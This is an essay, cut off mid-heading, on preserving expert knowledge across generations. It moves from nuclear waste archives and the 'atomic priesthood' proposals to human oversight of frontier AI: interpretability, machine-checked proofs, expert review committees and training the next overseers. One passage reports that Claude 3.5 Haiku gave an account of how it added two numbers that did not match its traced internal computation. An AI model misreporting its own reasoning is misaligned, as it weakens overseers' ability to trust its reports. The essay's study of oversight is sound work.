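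The Centre de la Manche in Normandy, France, is one of the few large disposal sites that have already closed. It received lower-hazard waste from 1969 to 1994 and keeps it near the surface. By the time of the NEA's final report, the site's operator, Andra, was drafting a key information file and favoured archiving records on permanent paper, which has an estimated life of 600 to 1,000 years. The site is a useful example because Andra has had to organise records for a facility that no longer receives waste. But Andra still monitors the site, so the archive has not yet been tested in the absence of the organisation that created it.

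Sweden is testing both of the NEA's sets of records. Its waste company, SKB, expects to seal the country's spent fuel repository at Forsmark towards the end of this century. SKB's *Preservation of information* describes a project at Linköping University that drafted a key information file for the repository from 2021 to 2025. In 2022 SKB tried the method for selecting essential records on its model of the local geology. The method worked at a general level but needed more detail for each subject. In autumn 2025 SKB began applying it to its repository for short-lived waste, which has been operating since 1988. This should better test whether staff can reduce an archive without losing what readers need to understand it, because the trial involves decades of real documents.

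Finland is closest to burying spent fuel. Posiva has a duty to prepare essential data for the state, which gives the eventual handover a legal basis. The NEA's review of 12 countries did not include Finland, so it does not show how Finland's rules compare. *Interim Field Report* (Carpenter, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 visit to the Finnish repository by a group that includes artists and is exploring how art might help to mark such sites for later generations.

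### Can today's files still be useful at closure?

The NEA advises planners to assume a future society more or less like our own, because nobody can model the alternatives. But participants at a May 2019 workshop in Stockholm, co-hosted by the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, widely agreed that current practice treats the future "in the image of the present" and is not a robust long-term strategy, according to *Information and memory for future decision making*.

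The same doubt came up in June 2026 at a workshop for the agency's expert group, described in *Futures Workshop on Nuclear Waste* (Holtorf, 2026). About 20 members from eight countries used the key information file to practise thinking about different futures. One concluded that a file designed today would be entirely meaningless when a repository closed, at least a century from now, and that only the lessons from designing it mattered.

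That objection seems too pessimistic for a single century. Engineers can still read technical reports from the 1920s, even if some assumptions seem strange to them. The objection is much stronger over a thousand years. It is also a good argument for having each generation rewrite the file, because rewriting gives newcomers a reason to learn the subject, as with the proof about finite simple groups.

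The programmes have passed their ideas on successfully so far. The two strategies that the Nordic group set out in 1993 still guide SKB, and the NEA's current group works from the reports of its 2011 project. The period since 1993 is about one working life, and staff and committees have changed several times. Throughout it, governments were planning and building repositories, so they had practical reasons to pay for the work. No national programme has yet had to keep its knowledge alive after planning and building ended.

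A regulator could test a set of essential records now by giving it to competent engineers who had never worked on the repository and asking them to redo part of the safety assessment without consulting anyone who had. Their questions would show what the records left out while the people who could answer them were still alive.

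## Should a closed body of experts hold the knowledge?

To run that test, a regulator would have to let outsiders read the files and would also need enough trained people to judge them. Two well-known proposals from the early decades of nuclear power would have entrusted such knowledge mainly to a permanent body of experts. Nobody has set up either body, so the case for and against them rests mostly on argument, though some existing institutions are similar enough to provide evidence.

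### Weinberg's permanent cadre

In 1972 Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote in *Science* that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an inexhaustible source of energy and in return demanded "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to. Weinberg thought waste would cause relatively little trouble as long as there were always intelligent people around to deal with the unexpected. Even waste in a salt mine might need a little surveillance to stop people drilling into it.

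In the same article, Weinberg used the word "priesthood" for the military people who guard against the accidental use of nuclear weapons, and he expected civilian nuclear energy to need something similar. He meant a priesthood's discipline and continuity, and did not propose a religion or a false story for the public.

In *Beyond the Technological Fix*, Weinberg (1978) wrote that the institutions running nuclear energy needed "a sort of immortality", like that of the professionals who had maintained the Dutch dikes for about 1,000 years. He admitted that no one could guarantee this, and recalled that Hitler had expected the Third Reich to last as long. But cathedrals, universities and Buddhist temples had survived for centuries, partly, he thought, because they were attached to a particular place. He therefore wanted to confine American reactors to about 100 permanent sites. Old reactors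 could stay there behind locked doors, because each generation would teach the next to leave them alone.

The Dutch example supports a more open institution than the one Weinberg wanted, since the water boards answer to the residents who pay for them. The flood of 1953 is harder to interpret, because the engineers' unheeded warnings could be a reason either to give experts more power or to make sure the public hears such warnings.

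Weinberg's case for a cadre depended on how large the industry might become. If each reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious accident each year, 100 reactors will have one every 200 years on average, but 10,000 reactors will have one every two years. In *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, Weinberg proposed strict security at the permanent sites, which would limit the freedom of perhaps 200,000 people so that the rest of society could keep theirs. That is a much larger group than the word "priesthood" usually suggests. Weinberg also thought that large, isolated sites such as Oak Ridge gave their staff a sense of professional commitment that smaller sites could not.

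Weinberg changed his emphasis after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. In *Nuclear Energy*, written that year, he put waste among the "lesser problems" and concentrated on the people who ran reactors. He noted that the superintendent of a nuclear plant earned about $40,000 a year, while the pilot of a transatlantic Boeing 747 earned about $100,000. He wanted operators to have the training, pay and status of an elite. He also wanted tougher regulation and a public that understood radiation, and suggested that households near a plant might have their own radiation detectors. These proposals are much closer to a licensed profession than to a closed order.

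Weinberg considered waste a lesser problem partly because he believed it would be no more hazardous after about 1,000 years than the uranium it came from. Posiva estimates that the spent fuel going into the Finnish repository, which still contains its plutonium, will take about 100,000 years to reach that level.

Weinberg's later writing relied more on technology. In *The future of nuclear energy* (1981), he made any major commitment to nuclear power conditional on a lower probability of accidents and on public acceptance of remote risks. In *New Life for Nuclear Power* (2003), he still expected "inherently safe" nuclear technologies to go on developing. Reactors that are safer by design depend less on their guardians, so he was partly relying on passive safety in place of the vigilance he called for in 1972.

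### Sebeok's priesthood and his relay

Thomas Sebeok's *Pandora's Box* (1982), an updated version of his advice to the Human Interference Task Force, proposed an "atomic priesthood" (his official report followed in 1984). This would be a commission of physicists, experts in radiation sickness, anthropologists, linguists, psychologists and others. It would choose its own members, stay independent of government, and be the only group to know the truth about a repository. Everyone else would be given what Sebeok called a "false trail", an invented legend and a ritual repeated every year, so that superstition would keep them away.

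He did not claim to know how to start such a tradition. The folklore specialists he consulted could think of no precedent except the curses on some Egyptian tombs, which had not deterred robbers. The task force left the priesthood out of its final report.

Sebeok's relay is a separate idea and needs no deception. He divided 10,000 years into about 300 generations and recommended writing the messages at the site for only the next three generations, in modern English with simple pictures. A second message would ask people to rewrite the first about 250 years later, in whatever form worked best then, and to pass on the same request. Archivists would also update and expand the scientific records as knowledge improved.

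The relay undermines the false trail, because anyone who read the plain English message at the site would learn what the priesthood was supposed to keep secret. Sebeok combined them because he saw that later generations might ignore the request to renew the message. The priesthood would make sure they obeyed, if necessary with a veiled threat of supernatural punishment.

A simpler precaution would be to make each message last longer. Renewing the message every 250 years for 10,000 years takes 39 renewals. If each has a 95% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance that all of them happen is about 14%. If each message stays readable for 500 years and renewal is still attempted every 250, people can make up for one missed renewal but not two in a row, and the chance of an unbroken relay rises to about 91%. The 95% is invented, and a long dark age could prevent several renewals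 in a row, but the comparison shows how much a margin for error helps.

### The costs of a closed body

Deceiving later generations would undermine the principle the task force itself relied on. *Knowledge Preservation for Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Mraz, 2018) quotes it from a 1980 government statement, under which the present generation must protect later societies from its waste, but those societies are responsible for the risks of their own "deliberate and informed acts". People who know only a legend cannot make an informed choice. The experts who designed WIPP's markers later adopted the opposite of Sebeok's rule and required messages to be truthful and informative.

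Deception also has a practical drawback, because people who follow a rule without knowing the reason cannot tell when the rule has gone wrong. Arsen Darnay, whom Sebeok credits with a similar idea for a priesthood, had already explored this in a science-fiction story, *Aspic's Mystery*. Its priests look after plutonium but have forgotten that it is waste, and they regard radiation sickness as a sign of the plutonium's love. A secret order would have no outsiders able to point out such a mistake, though the story is not evidence that the mistake would happen.

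A defender of Sebeok could reply that a frightening legend might protect people who no longer understood radioactivity, as in the WIPP panel's scenario of a half-recovered civilisation. It might, but a legend does not have to be false to survive, and ritual can help people remember a warning without hiding the reason for it. Japanese villagers, for example, have used commemorations to pass on true warnings about tsunamis.

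Experts who mostly talk to one another can share an honest mistake. Weinberg recalled that before Three Mile Island, everyone in the nuclear enterprise was fairly comfortable with the official estimate of the risk of a meltdown, 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, which the physicist Norman Rasmussen had produced in 1975. As far as Weinberg could tell, Rasmussen's study had not considered the combination of closed valves, malfunctions and operator errors that caused the accident. A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis had already concluded that the study understated the uncertainty of its estimate.

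Five large power reactors, including one at Three Mile Island, have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is within the tenfold margin of error that Rasmussen allowed, but five times the estimate that had reassured the industry. Lewis's group consisted of specialists, so an outside check can come from experts as long as they did not produce the original answer and their careers do not depend on it.

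Custodians who choose their own successors would also have power that nobody could take away. Sebeok would have let his commission use whatever means of enforcement it had. If its members began to act in their own interest, the public would not have the information to notice or any way to dismiss them. The semiotician Susanne Hauser, whom Mraz cites, asked whether it was responsible to leave the solution to the people who had caused the problem.

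Weinberg himself gave a reason to limit what experts decide. *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*, in The New Atlantis, credits him with coining "trans-science" in 1972 for matters on which science cannot give clear answers, such as the health effects of radiation and the safety of nuclear power. The article criticises advocates of nuclear power who push the public aside as though science had settled these matters. A custodian may know better than anyone how a repository works, but that knowledge gives them no special authority over how much risk other people should accept.

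A small body of experts is fragile too, as the few ageing specialists on the finite simple groups realised. Secrecy makes recruiting harder, since nobody can become interested in a subject they have never heard of. A group that picks its own members may also choose people with similar training and opinions, who are likely to make the same mistakes. Similar worries arise wherever a few organisations employ most of the experts, as in advanced AI.

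### Open professions

The arguments for closed custodians are serious, but most of them do not require secrecy. A self-governing body can plan beyond the next election. Universities appoint their own staff and have survived for centuries, yet they publish their work and teach outsiders. On standards, Weinberg argued that a large site would attract able people and keep a record of its mistakes, so that a mishap on one reactor would not recur on another five years later. An outside inspector can read that record without weakening it, and can pass the lessons on to other sites.

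Licensing is one way to maintain standards in public. It kept American merchant officers learning to navigate by the stars after the Naval Academy had dropped the subject, though one case doesn't show that licensing usually works. Examiners may also test outdated knowledge, as medical faculties did when they taught Galen's anatomy. A regulator also needs enough independence to refuse a licence. Weinberg thought a public body might give more weight to safety than a private company would, but would be harder to regulate.

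Secrecy is easier to justify for details that would help someone build a weapon. Even then, the custodians can accept outside checks. Congress's auditors examined the failure to remake Fogbank and published the causes, cost and delay without revealing how to make it. Such auditors depend on insiders for much of the technical information, so they may be better at spotting a missed deadline than a subtle error in physics. Secrecy is harder to justify for the location of a repository and the danger it poses, because people can avoid a hazard only if they know about it.

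Some proposals spread responsibility much more widely. In the early 1980s, a German journal of semiotics asked specialists how to warn people 10,000 years ahead, and one suggestion was that states set up a chamber for future affairs. The artists Erich Berger and Mari Keto took the idea to an extreme in *Open Care*, a thought experiment in which a family keeps a small quantity of radioactive waste at home and each generation uses simple instruments to check whether it has become safe. A household could learn to take the measurement but would still need specialists if a container leaked, so spreading awareness widely does not remove the need for a smaller number of people with deep skill.

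### Rolling stewardship or final disposal

Opening up the body of custodians does not settle whether the safety of the waste should depend on custodians at all. Supporters of *rolling stewardship* think it should, at least until someone finds a better solution. Mraz, who works at the Austrian Institute of Ecology and wrote partly for campaign groups, traces the term to the US National Research Council in 1995. Another American institute developed the idea in 1999 for contaminated sites that nobody could clean completely, and the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility then applied it to nuclear waste.

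Under the coalition's plan, the waste stays in monitored, retrievable packages. Every 20 years, the custodians review its condition, repackage it if necessary and renew the instructions. Each generation formally hands responsibility to the next, perhaps at a ceremony. The organisation in charge is independent of the companies that produced the waste. The coalition contrasts this with "abandonment", its term for burying waste with the intention of forgetting it.

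The main argument for rolling stewardship is that people can notice and correct a mistake only if they are still watching. Predictions about waste sites have gone wrong within decades, as the one about Riverton's groundwater did. According to a 2016 article in *Nature* that Mraz cites, if a recent increase in drilling at WIPP continued, there would be 148 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. That is about three times the number implied by the 1996 safety rules.

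Rolling stewardship also gives custodians regular practice. Like the carpenters at Ise, they would do the work every 20 years or so beside people who had done it before, whereas the guardians of a sealed repository would mostly look after files and instruments.

But Ise also illustrates the main objection. The carpenters could start again with fresh timber after the 123-year gap in rebuilding, but waste containers left alone for that long might leak. Sebeok described a tank at West Valley, near Buffalo, that held 560,000 gallons of liquid waste in 1982. The tank was expected to last 40 years, while the waste would remain dangerous for thousands of years.

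The risk of rolling stewardship depends heavily on how long it has to continue. Suppose there is a 1% chance in every 20-year period of a lapse long enough to cause a serious leak. The chance of avoiding such a lapse is about 95% over a century, 61% over 1,000 years and less than 1% over 10,000 years. Rolling stewardship could therefore be a reasonable way to wait 50 years for a better technology, but a poor choice if no better technology arrives.

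The coalition also asserts that information can easily pass to the next generation. The record of nuclear and industrial waste sites is strong evidence that this is not easy. Many of those sites had no organised handover, so a review every 20 years would probably preserve information better, but nobody has tested such a review over several generations.

Supporters of disposal argue that rock can keep isolating waste through wars and economic collapse. Weinberg pointed to Oklo in Gabon, where natural nuclear reactions once ran underground for about 500,000 years. Almost all the plutonium and many of the other products stayed in place for nearly two billion years without anyone looking after them. Oklo is impressive evidence that rock can hold such materials, but it does not prove that a particular repository will. Engineers dig tunnels into a repository's rock, and scientists could study Oklo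 only because its deposits had survived.

Both sides can cite a 2014 accident at WIPP, in which a drum burst underground after its contents reacted with an organic cat litter that workers had used as an absorbent. Supporters of stewardship can say that experts had packed the drum wrongly and that monitors detected the release. Supporters of disposal can answer that the repository was still open and ventilated, and that a burst drum would matter much less once the salt had closed around it.

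Mraz sees risks in existing stores too. Containers and buildings age, many were not designed to last a century or more, and thieves might seek material for weapons. Mraz still wants waste to remain retrievable until there is a fully satisfactory solution. But a society might wait indefinitely for a solution that satisfies everyone, while the stores grow older and fuller.

### What the present owes to later generations

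Engineers and social scientists could in principle settle part of this dispute by studying how quickly containers corrode, how well rock isolates waste, how often institutions lapse and whether a better way to treat the waste is likely. People who agreed on all the answers could still disagree about what is fair.

European law requires countries to avoid placing any undue burden on later generations. Disposal fits that principle well, because the people who used the electricity pay for the repository and their descendants do not have to maintain it. But disposal also decides for those descendants and leaves them with whatever risk remains. Rolling stewardship gives them more freedom to choose, but also a duty they never accepted. People who think later generations are mainly owed protection will tend to prefer disposal, while those who give more weight to their right to decide will be more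 willing to leave them the work.

Money can reduce the unfairness of stewardship but not remove it. A fund of slightly more than twice the cost of repackaging the waste once, earning 2% a year above inflation, could pay for repackaging every 20 years indefinitely. Workers in each generation would still have to handle the waste, and everyone would depend on the fund and its managers surviving.

The Nuclear Energy Agency takes a middle position. It relies on passive safety, but has "no intention to abandon these repositories or to lose oversight of them", and wants people to remember them for as long as possible. The rock and engineered barriers would remain if this oversight failed, whereas little might be left to contain the waste if rolling stewardship failed. This is a good reason to prefer the agency's approach when the waste will outlast any plausible institution.

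The middle position does not fully satisfy supporters of stewardship, because waste is much harder to retrieve from a sealed repository than from a store. It also gives governments an excuse to neglect oversight, because the official safety case does not depend on it. The European Commission reviewed national waste programmes in 2017 and found that most contained little about preserving knowledge after closure. Plans for deep repositories generally left out what would happen after closure. A government that seals its waste underground will have to create reasons for people to keep studying it, because the waste will no longer provide routine work.

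## Who understands frontier AI now

AI models do a growing share of the technical work at the companies that build them. Staff there may get too little practice even though there is plenty of work, whereas the guardians of a sealed repository may have too little work to stay in practice. Whether people can still oversee AI models depends on their ability to build and train a model, explain how a particular model produces its behaviour, and judge whether its output is right. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A mathematician who has never trained a model may judge its proofs better than the engineers who built it, and those engineers may be unable to explain how the model found the proofs.

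### Who can build the strongest models

Most people who have built frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time, work for a few companies. Universities teach the general methods, and their students can train small models. But Collins found that building the lasers he studied depended on tacit knowledge. If training a frontier model does too, a course cannot replace working beside people who have done it. Companies also keep some know-how secret.

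Outsiders often cannot even use the strongest models. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the proof came from an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which outside mathematicians do use. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone but raised the question of open access to research tools.

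People who check the companies' results may need the companies' help too. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of computer-checkable code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the British mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at the code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, describes what happened. His own machine ran out of memory, and he refused to comment on the proof until he had seen the code run. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The loan does not make his check less reliable, but a company can withdraw such help, and a checker would then have to find a similar machine elsewhere.

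Some experts work outside the companies. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute employ specialists who test frontier models, though they depend on developers for access to unreleased ones. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and a university with enough computers can study those models directly. The group that understands frontier AI is therefore less closed than the priesthood Sebeok imagined, and it formed because of cost and commercial secrecy rather than by design.

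### Explaining what a model does

Engineers create a modern AI model by training it, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than by writing the rules it follows. They can read every number and repeat every calculation and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers who study this question, in a field called interpretability, can often identify a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, then strengthen or suppress it and see whether the output changes. But they cannot fully explain a frontier model, or inspect one and guarantee that it will never behave in a certain way.

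In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time, added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, together giving 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one, which did not match what they had traced. The tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those were short. That figure is too old to describe the models of late 2026, but tracing one sum is far easier than explaining why an agent made a certain decision after hours of work.

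### Proofs that nobody has read

Even if people cannot explain how a model works, they may be able to judge what it produces. Mathematics is a favourable test of this, because a mathematical statement is either true or false and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the most famous open question about prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), no one has read all of it, but the maintainers of Lean and its library certified it within a day.

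McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs that OpenAI released in October and checked that they were internally consistent, though he admitted that he understood none of them. Anyone with suitable software and patience can now confirm that a proof is valid, whereas mathematicians once had to understand the argument to do so.

People still have to check that the computer has proved the right theorem. Buzzard gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. But the code uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot the mistake at once.

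Longer statements are harder to check. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, roughly one for every 7,700 lines in the whole proof. Because a computer checks the proof, people have much less to read. Yet Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement impossible to prove.

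When a paper comes with Lean code, the computer has sometimes checked less than a reader might assume. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Among 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counts about 38, or 13%, for which the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary, and OpenAI had never said otherwise.

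The papers without Lean code need ordinary review, and their authors have already withdrawn three because of a sign error. AI can also help with this review. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that, without a formal proof checker, found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. A flawed written argument does not make its theorem false, as the 1986 error in the classification showed. But someone also has to assess the AI reviewer's objections, and few people can do that in the most specialised areas.

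### The Yang–Mills committee

The best account of what human experts still contribute comes from a committee that examined an AI proof in physics. OpenAI had a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the modern description of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. It approached a group of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross, who had neither expected nor asked for the result. The written version alone ran to 1,147 pages (Lausson 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*).

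Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard part is deciding whether the theorem proved is the one announced. The committee therefore did not check the proof line by line. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, and checking the code against the written argument.

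The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction relies on.

A proof checker could not have done the committee's part of the work, because Lean can only confirm that a conclusion follows from its definitions. Someone had to know what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory and recognise that a condition was missing. Gross shared a Nobel Prize for explaining how the strong force behaves at short distances, and another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills prize problem. Both are in their eighties. The other three members are younger, so the committee's knowledge is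 less likely to be lost than that of the experts on finite simple groups, but all five learned the subject long before a machine could do such work.

Some scientists objected to the committee's decision to hold back OpenAI's material during the review. Douglas and colleagues argue that the weak theorem and missing credits justify a short, fixed delay, so that a result can appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they concede that the group applying such a policy should not set it. On 25 November they released everything they still held, marked as unassessed, along with the problems they knew of. They plan to recruit more experts and hold meetings to help the wider community understand the results.

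### Finding out why a theorem is true

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372 major results that OpenAI published on 6 October. A day later, it seemed to Aaronson that humans had understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is intractable. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, and she tried to read OpenAI's proof that night.

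Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she could not follow it without AI help. It cited irrelevant work and did not explain how its methods avoided known impossibility results. When she asked GPT-6 Astra what a central part of the construction achieved, it had to assemble the answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. Still, by the end of the evening she could say that the proof used a strange new recursive code, unlike the ones researchers in the field had been using. She suspected a more natural proof might exist, and thought there was a lot to learn from this one.

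With AI help, Moshkovitz found the main idea of an alien proof within hours, which is encouraging. But she knew which impossibility results to ask about because she had spent years on the problem. A student who first met the conjecture after a machine had solved it might not know what was odd about the solution.

The Riemann proof poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". As with the computer-checked classification, mathematicians can use the theorem safely but cannot yet adapt its proof to another problem, unless an AI system does that too.

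Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that useful answers cannot be separated from understanding, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. The Yang–Mills case supports this, since the first formal theorem was slightly weaker than needed. A better model might have chosen the stronger statement, but someone would still have had to decide whether to trust its choice.

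De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and say that the AI results are not proofs, because a proof has to be something people can share and that gives them insight. This is mainly a disagreement about the word "proof". The Riemann hypothesis is true whatever we call the argument for it, and mathematicians can safely rely on it. Their definition does draw attention to the work of turning the argument into one people can share and learn from, which remains unfinished after the computer has checked the code.

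The mathematician Terence Tao calls that task "proof digestion". In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao proposed giving less prestige to whoever proves a theorem first and more to those who explain, review and improve the proof, until the theorem has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Whether universities will reward such work is uncertain, and recruiting people for it could be hard, judging by the slow rewriting of the classification.

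Some researchers maintain their understanding of AI-assisted work by limiting what they delegate. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) lists the seven lemmas and propositions that its authors had AI models prove. They generated the proofs one at a time and reviewed each before adding it. The main ideas were their own, though talking to ChatGPT about existing tools in geometry helped them greatly. They understand their paper as well as mathematicians normally do. But they took from April 2025 to February 2026 to reach the main ideas, and a company that wants hundreds of results in a month cannot work this way.

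### Where a computer cannot settle the answer

Most subjects have nothing like Lean. Bisht and colleagues point out that in materials science, a standard calculation can take hours and only indirectly indicates whether a material will be stable. Making the material can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result.

Theoretical physics lies somewhere in between, because physicists can calculate an answer but have no automatic way to confirm it. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 unpublished research problems that would each take a leading expert about a day. GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90% of them. When Raju's team showed it the human solutions to the rest and asked it to find its mistakes, it correctly identified that most of the mistakes were in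 the human solutions. It had solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

The physicists had written faulty answers but could recognise the faults once the model's output drew their attention to them. This is a form of oversight, and it is easier than solving the problem unaided. But it works only if the output directs experts to the right places, and nobody would have looked again if the model's answers had contained the same mistakes as theirs. Raju does not plan a second version of the test, because his contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could. Examiners who cannot write a harder question with a known answer have lost a simple way to find out when a model is wrong.

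If they ask several models and compare the answers, agreement among the models is weaker evidence than agreement among people who have reasoned independently. Bisht and colleagues found that 12 frontier models from four companies tended to converge on similar ideas when asked for scientific hypotheses.

Software companies already face this problem. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in spring 2026, from fields such as defence, banking and aviation. One described AI as "a genius junior engineer" whose work needs constant validation. In one national ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the rules for it. Most interviewees were senior architects or above, with about 10 to more than 40 years' experience, so they had learned to judge software before AI wrote much of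 it. Bosch and colleagues list an organisation's ability to sustain its workforce's skills among the eight things that determine how far it can trust its AI systems.

### Who is learning the work

Young people's employment is an early sign of whether such skills will last. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Exposed jobs include much of the junior programming work where people learn to check code.

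Evidence from other countries makes it harder to blame AI for the whole gap. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but it detected no fall in total employment. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, so a weak labour market may explain much of the decline in Canada.

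Fewer Americans are also studying computing. Business Standard reported in October that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science had fallen by more than 12% in a year, using figures from the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects data from US universities. Enrolment fell 18% over two years, which implies a drop of roughly 7% in the first. Graduate enrolment fell 27% over the same two years. That matters more for research, although graduate numbers also depend on how many foreign students can get visas. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so students appear to be choosing other subjects rather than avoiding university.

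These figures measure how many people are entering a field, and so far they are little evidence of how much its members understand. If careers last 40 years and each new cohort is 20% smaller than those before the drop, the workforce shrinks each year by only 0.5% of its original size. It is 5% smaller after a decade and 20% smaller only when everyone from the older cohorts has retired. The French combination of fewer young recruits and a steady headcount would fit either the early years of such a decline or a temporary slump. Two or three years of data cannot distinguish the two, so they do not show that a loss across generations has begun.

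The enrolment figures also don't measure how many people are training in AI safety. Computing degrees cover many other subjects, such as databases and web design, and safety researchers also come from mathematics, physics and philosophy, often through short fellowships. The number of safety researchers could grow while computer science enrolment falls, particularly if students who expect AI to take over routine programming decide to study AI itself. Having fewer computer science graduates would still make it harder to recruit people with the technical background that much of this research needs.

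Headcounts also miss changes in what each student learns. Kagan-Kans describes how Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to reproduce the core of a Turkish physicist's doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Such calculations also taught students to notice when an answer was wrong, and the physicists Kagan-Kans interviewed are now asking how else to train their successors. Contact between colleagues may be declining as well. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and others, which linked the use of AI to 22% less engagement between scientists. The study does not show that beginners would have learned anything from the missing contact, but tacit knowledge has few other ways to spread.

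## Proposals for keeping people able to oversee AI

The most detailed plans for keeping technical understanding alive come from nuclear waste programmes, but only some of them suit AI. A correct description of a repository's tunnels and contents stays correct, whereas a frontier model may have a successor within months. Sweden took four years to draft its key information file. If a file on a frontier model took as long, few people would still be using the model by the time the draft was finished.

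AI also has no equivalent of the bedrock that contains buried waste if people stop monitoring it, so a lapse in oversight could do harm at once. However, people use AI constantly and are unlikely to forget that it exists, and its developers earn enough to pay for oversight. The custodians of a sealed repository may have neither advantage. Unlike buried waste, AI can also answer questions and teach.

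Planners for AI can therefore mostly ignore monuments, durable paper and messages to strangers, but the lessons about people apply much better. Hungary's waste agency had data that nobody could evaluate, and Fogbank's makers could not record an impurity whose importance they had not noticed. A company that kept every training log but lost its engineers could have both problems. The National Research Council's advice to expect controls to fail, and to give several organisations overlapping duties, matters even more for AI, which has no equivalent of the rock that contains buried waste when other controls fail.

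The time scale is also shorter. Many people who learned to write and check software before AI did most of that work still have their jobs, and the youngest will retire around 2060. Until then, they can train successors and judge whether the training worked.

### Practice and examinations without AI

Employers could make overseers do some of the work themselves. A software team might program without AI for half a day each week, or about a tenth of its working time. This would maintain the basic skills people need when a system fails. But overseers spend more time judging AI's work than doing it themselves, so examiners should also give them AI output with planted mistakes and count how many the overseers find.

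*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* recommends that schools use oral defences, short notes on where a student corrected the model, and tasks that add a new constraint. Employers could adapt these methods. For example, an examiner might ask an engineer why an agent's change to a program is safe, then alter one requirement and ask what else would have to change.

Repeating comparable tests over several years would show whether skills were declining, and would be much more reliable than asking staff. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Those tools are obsolete, so the 19% figure means little now, but the trial still shows how badly people can judge their own performance.

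Two objections are that unaided practice will become an empty formality as AI improves, and that firms that pay for it will lose business to firms that don't. A licensing rule that bound every firm in a country would remove the disadvantage among those firms, but not against foreign rivals. The first objection is harder to answer, because practising a task that AI does far better may teach people little about checking the AI's work, and examiners may run out of hard questions, as Suvrat Raju's physicists did. Planting mistakes helps because an examiner who puts an error in a correct proof knows where it is, even if they could never have written the proof. But planted mistakes may be easier to find than the ones AI makes by itself. Examiners would also have to make exceptions for disabled people who depend on AI tools.

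### Protected junior posts

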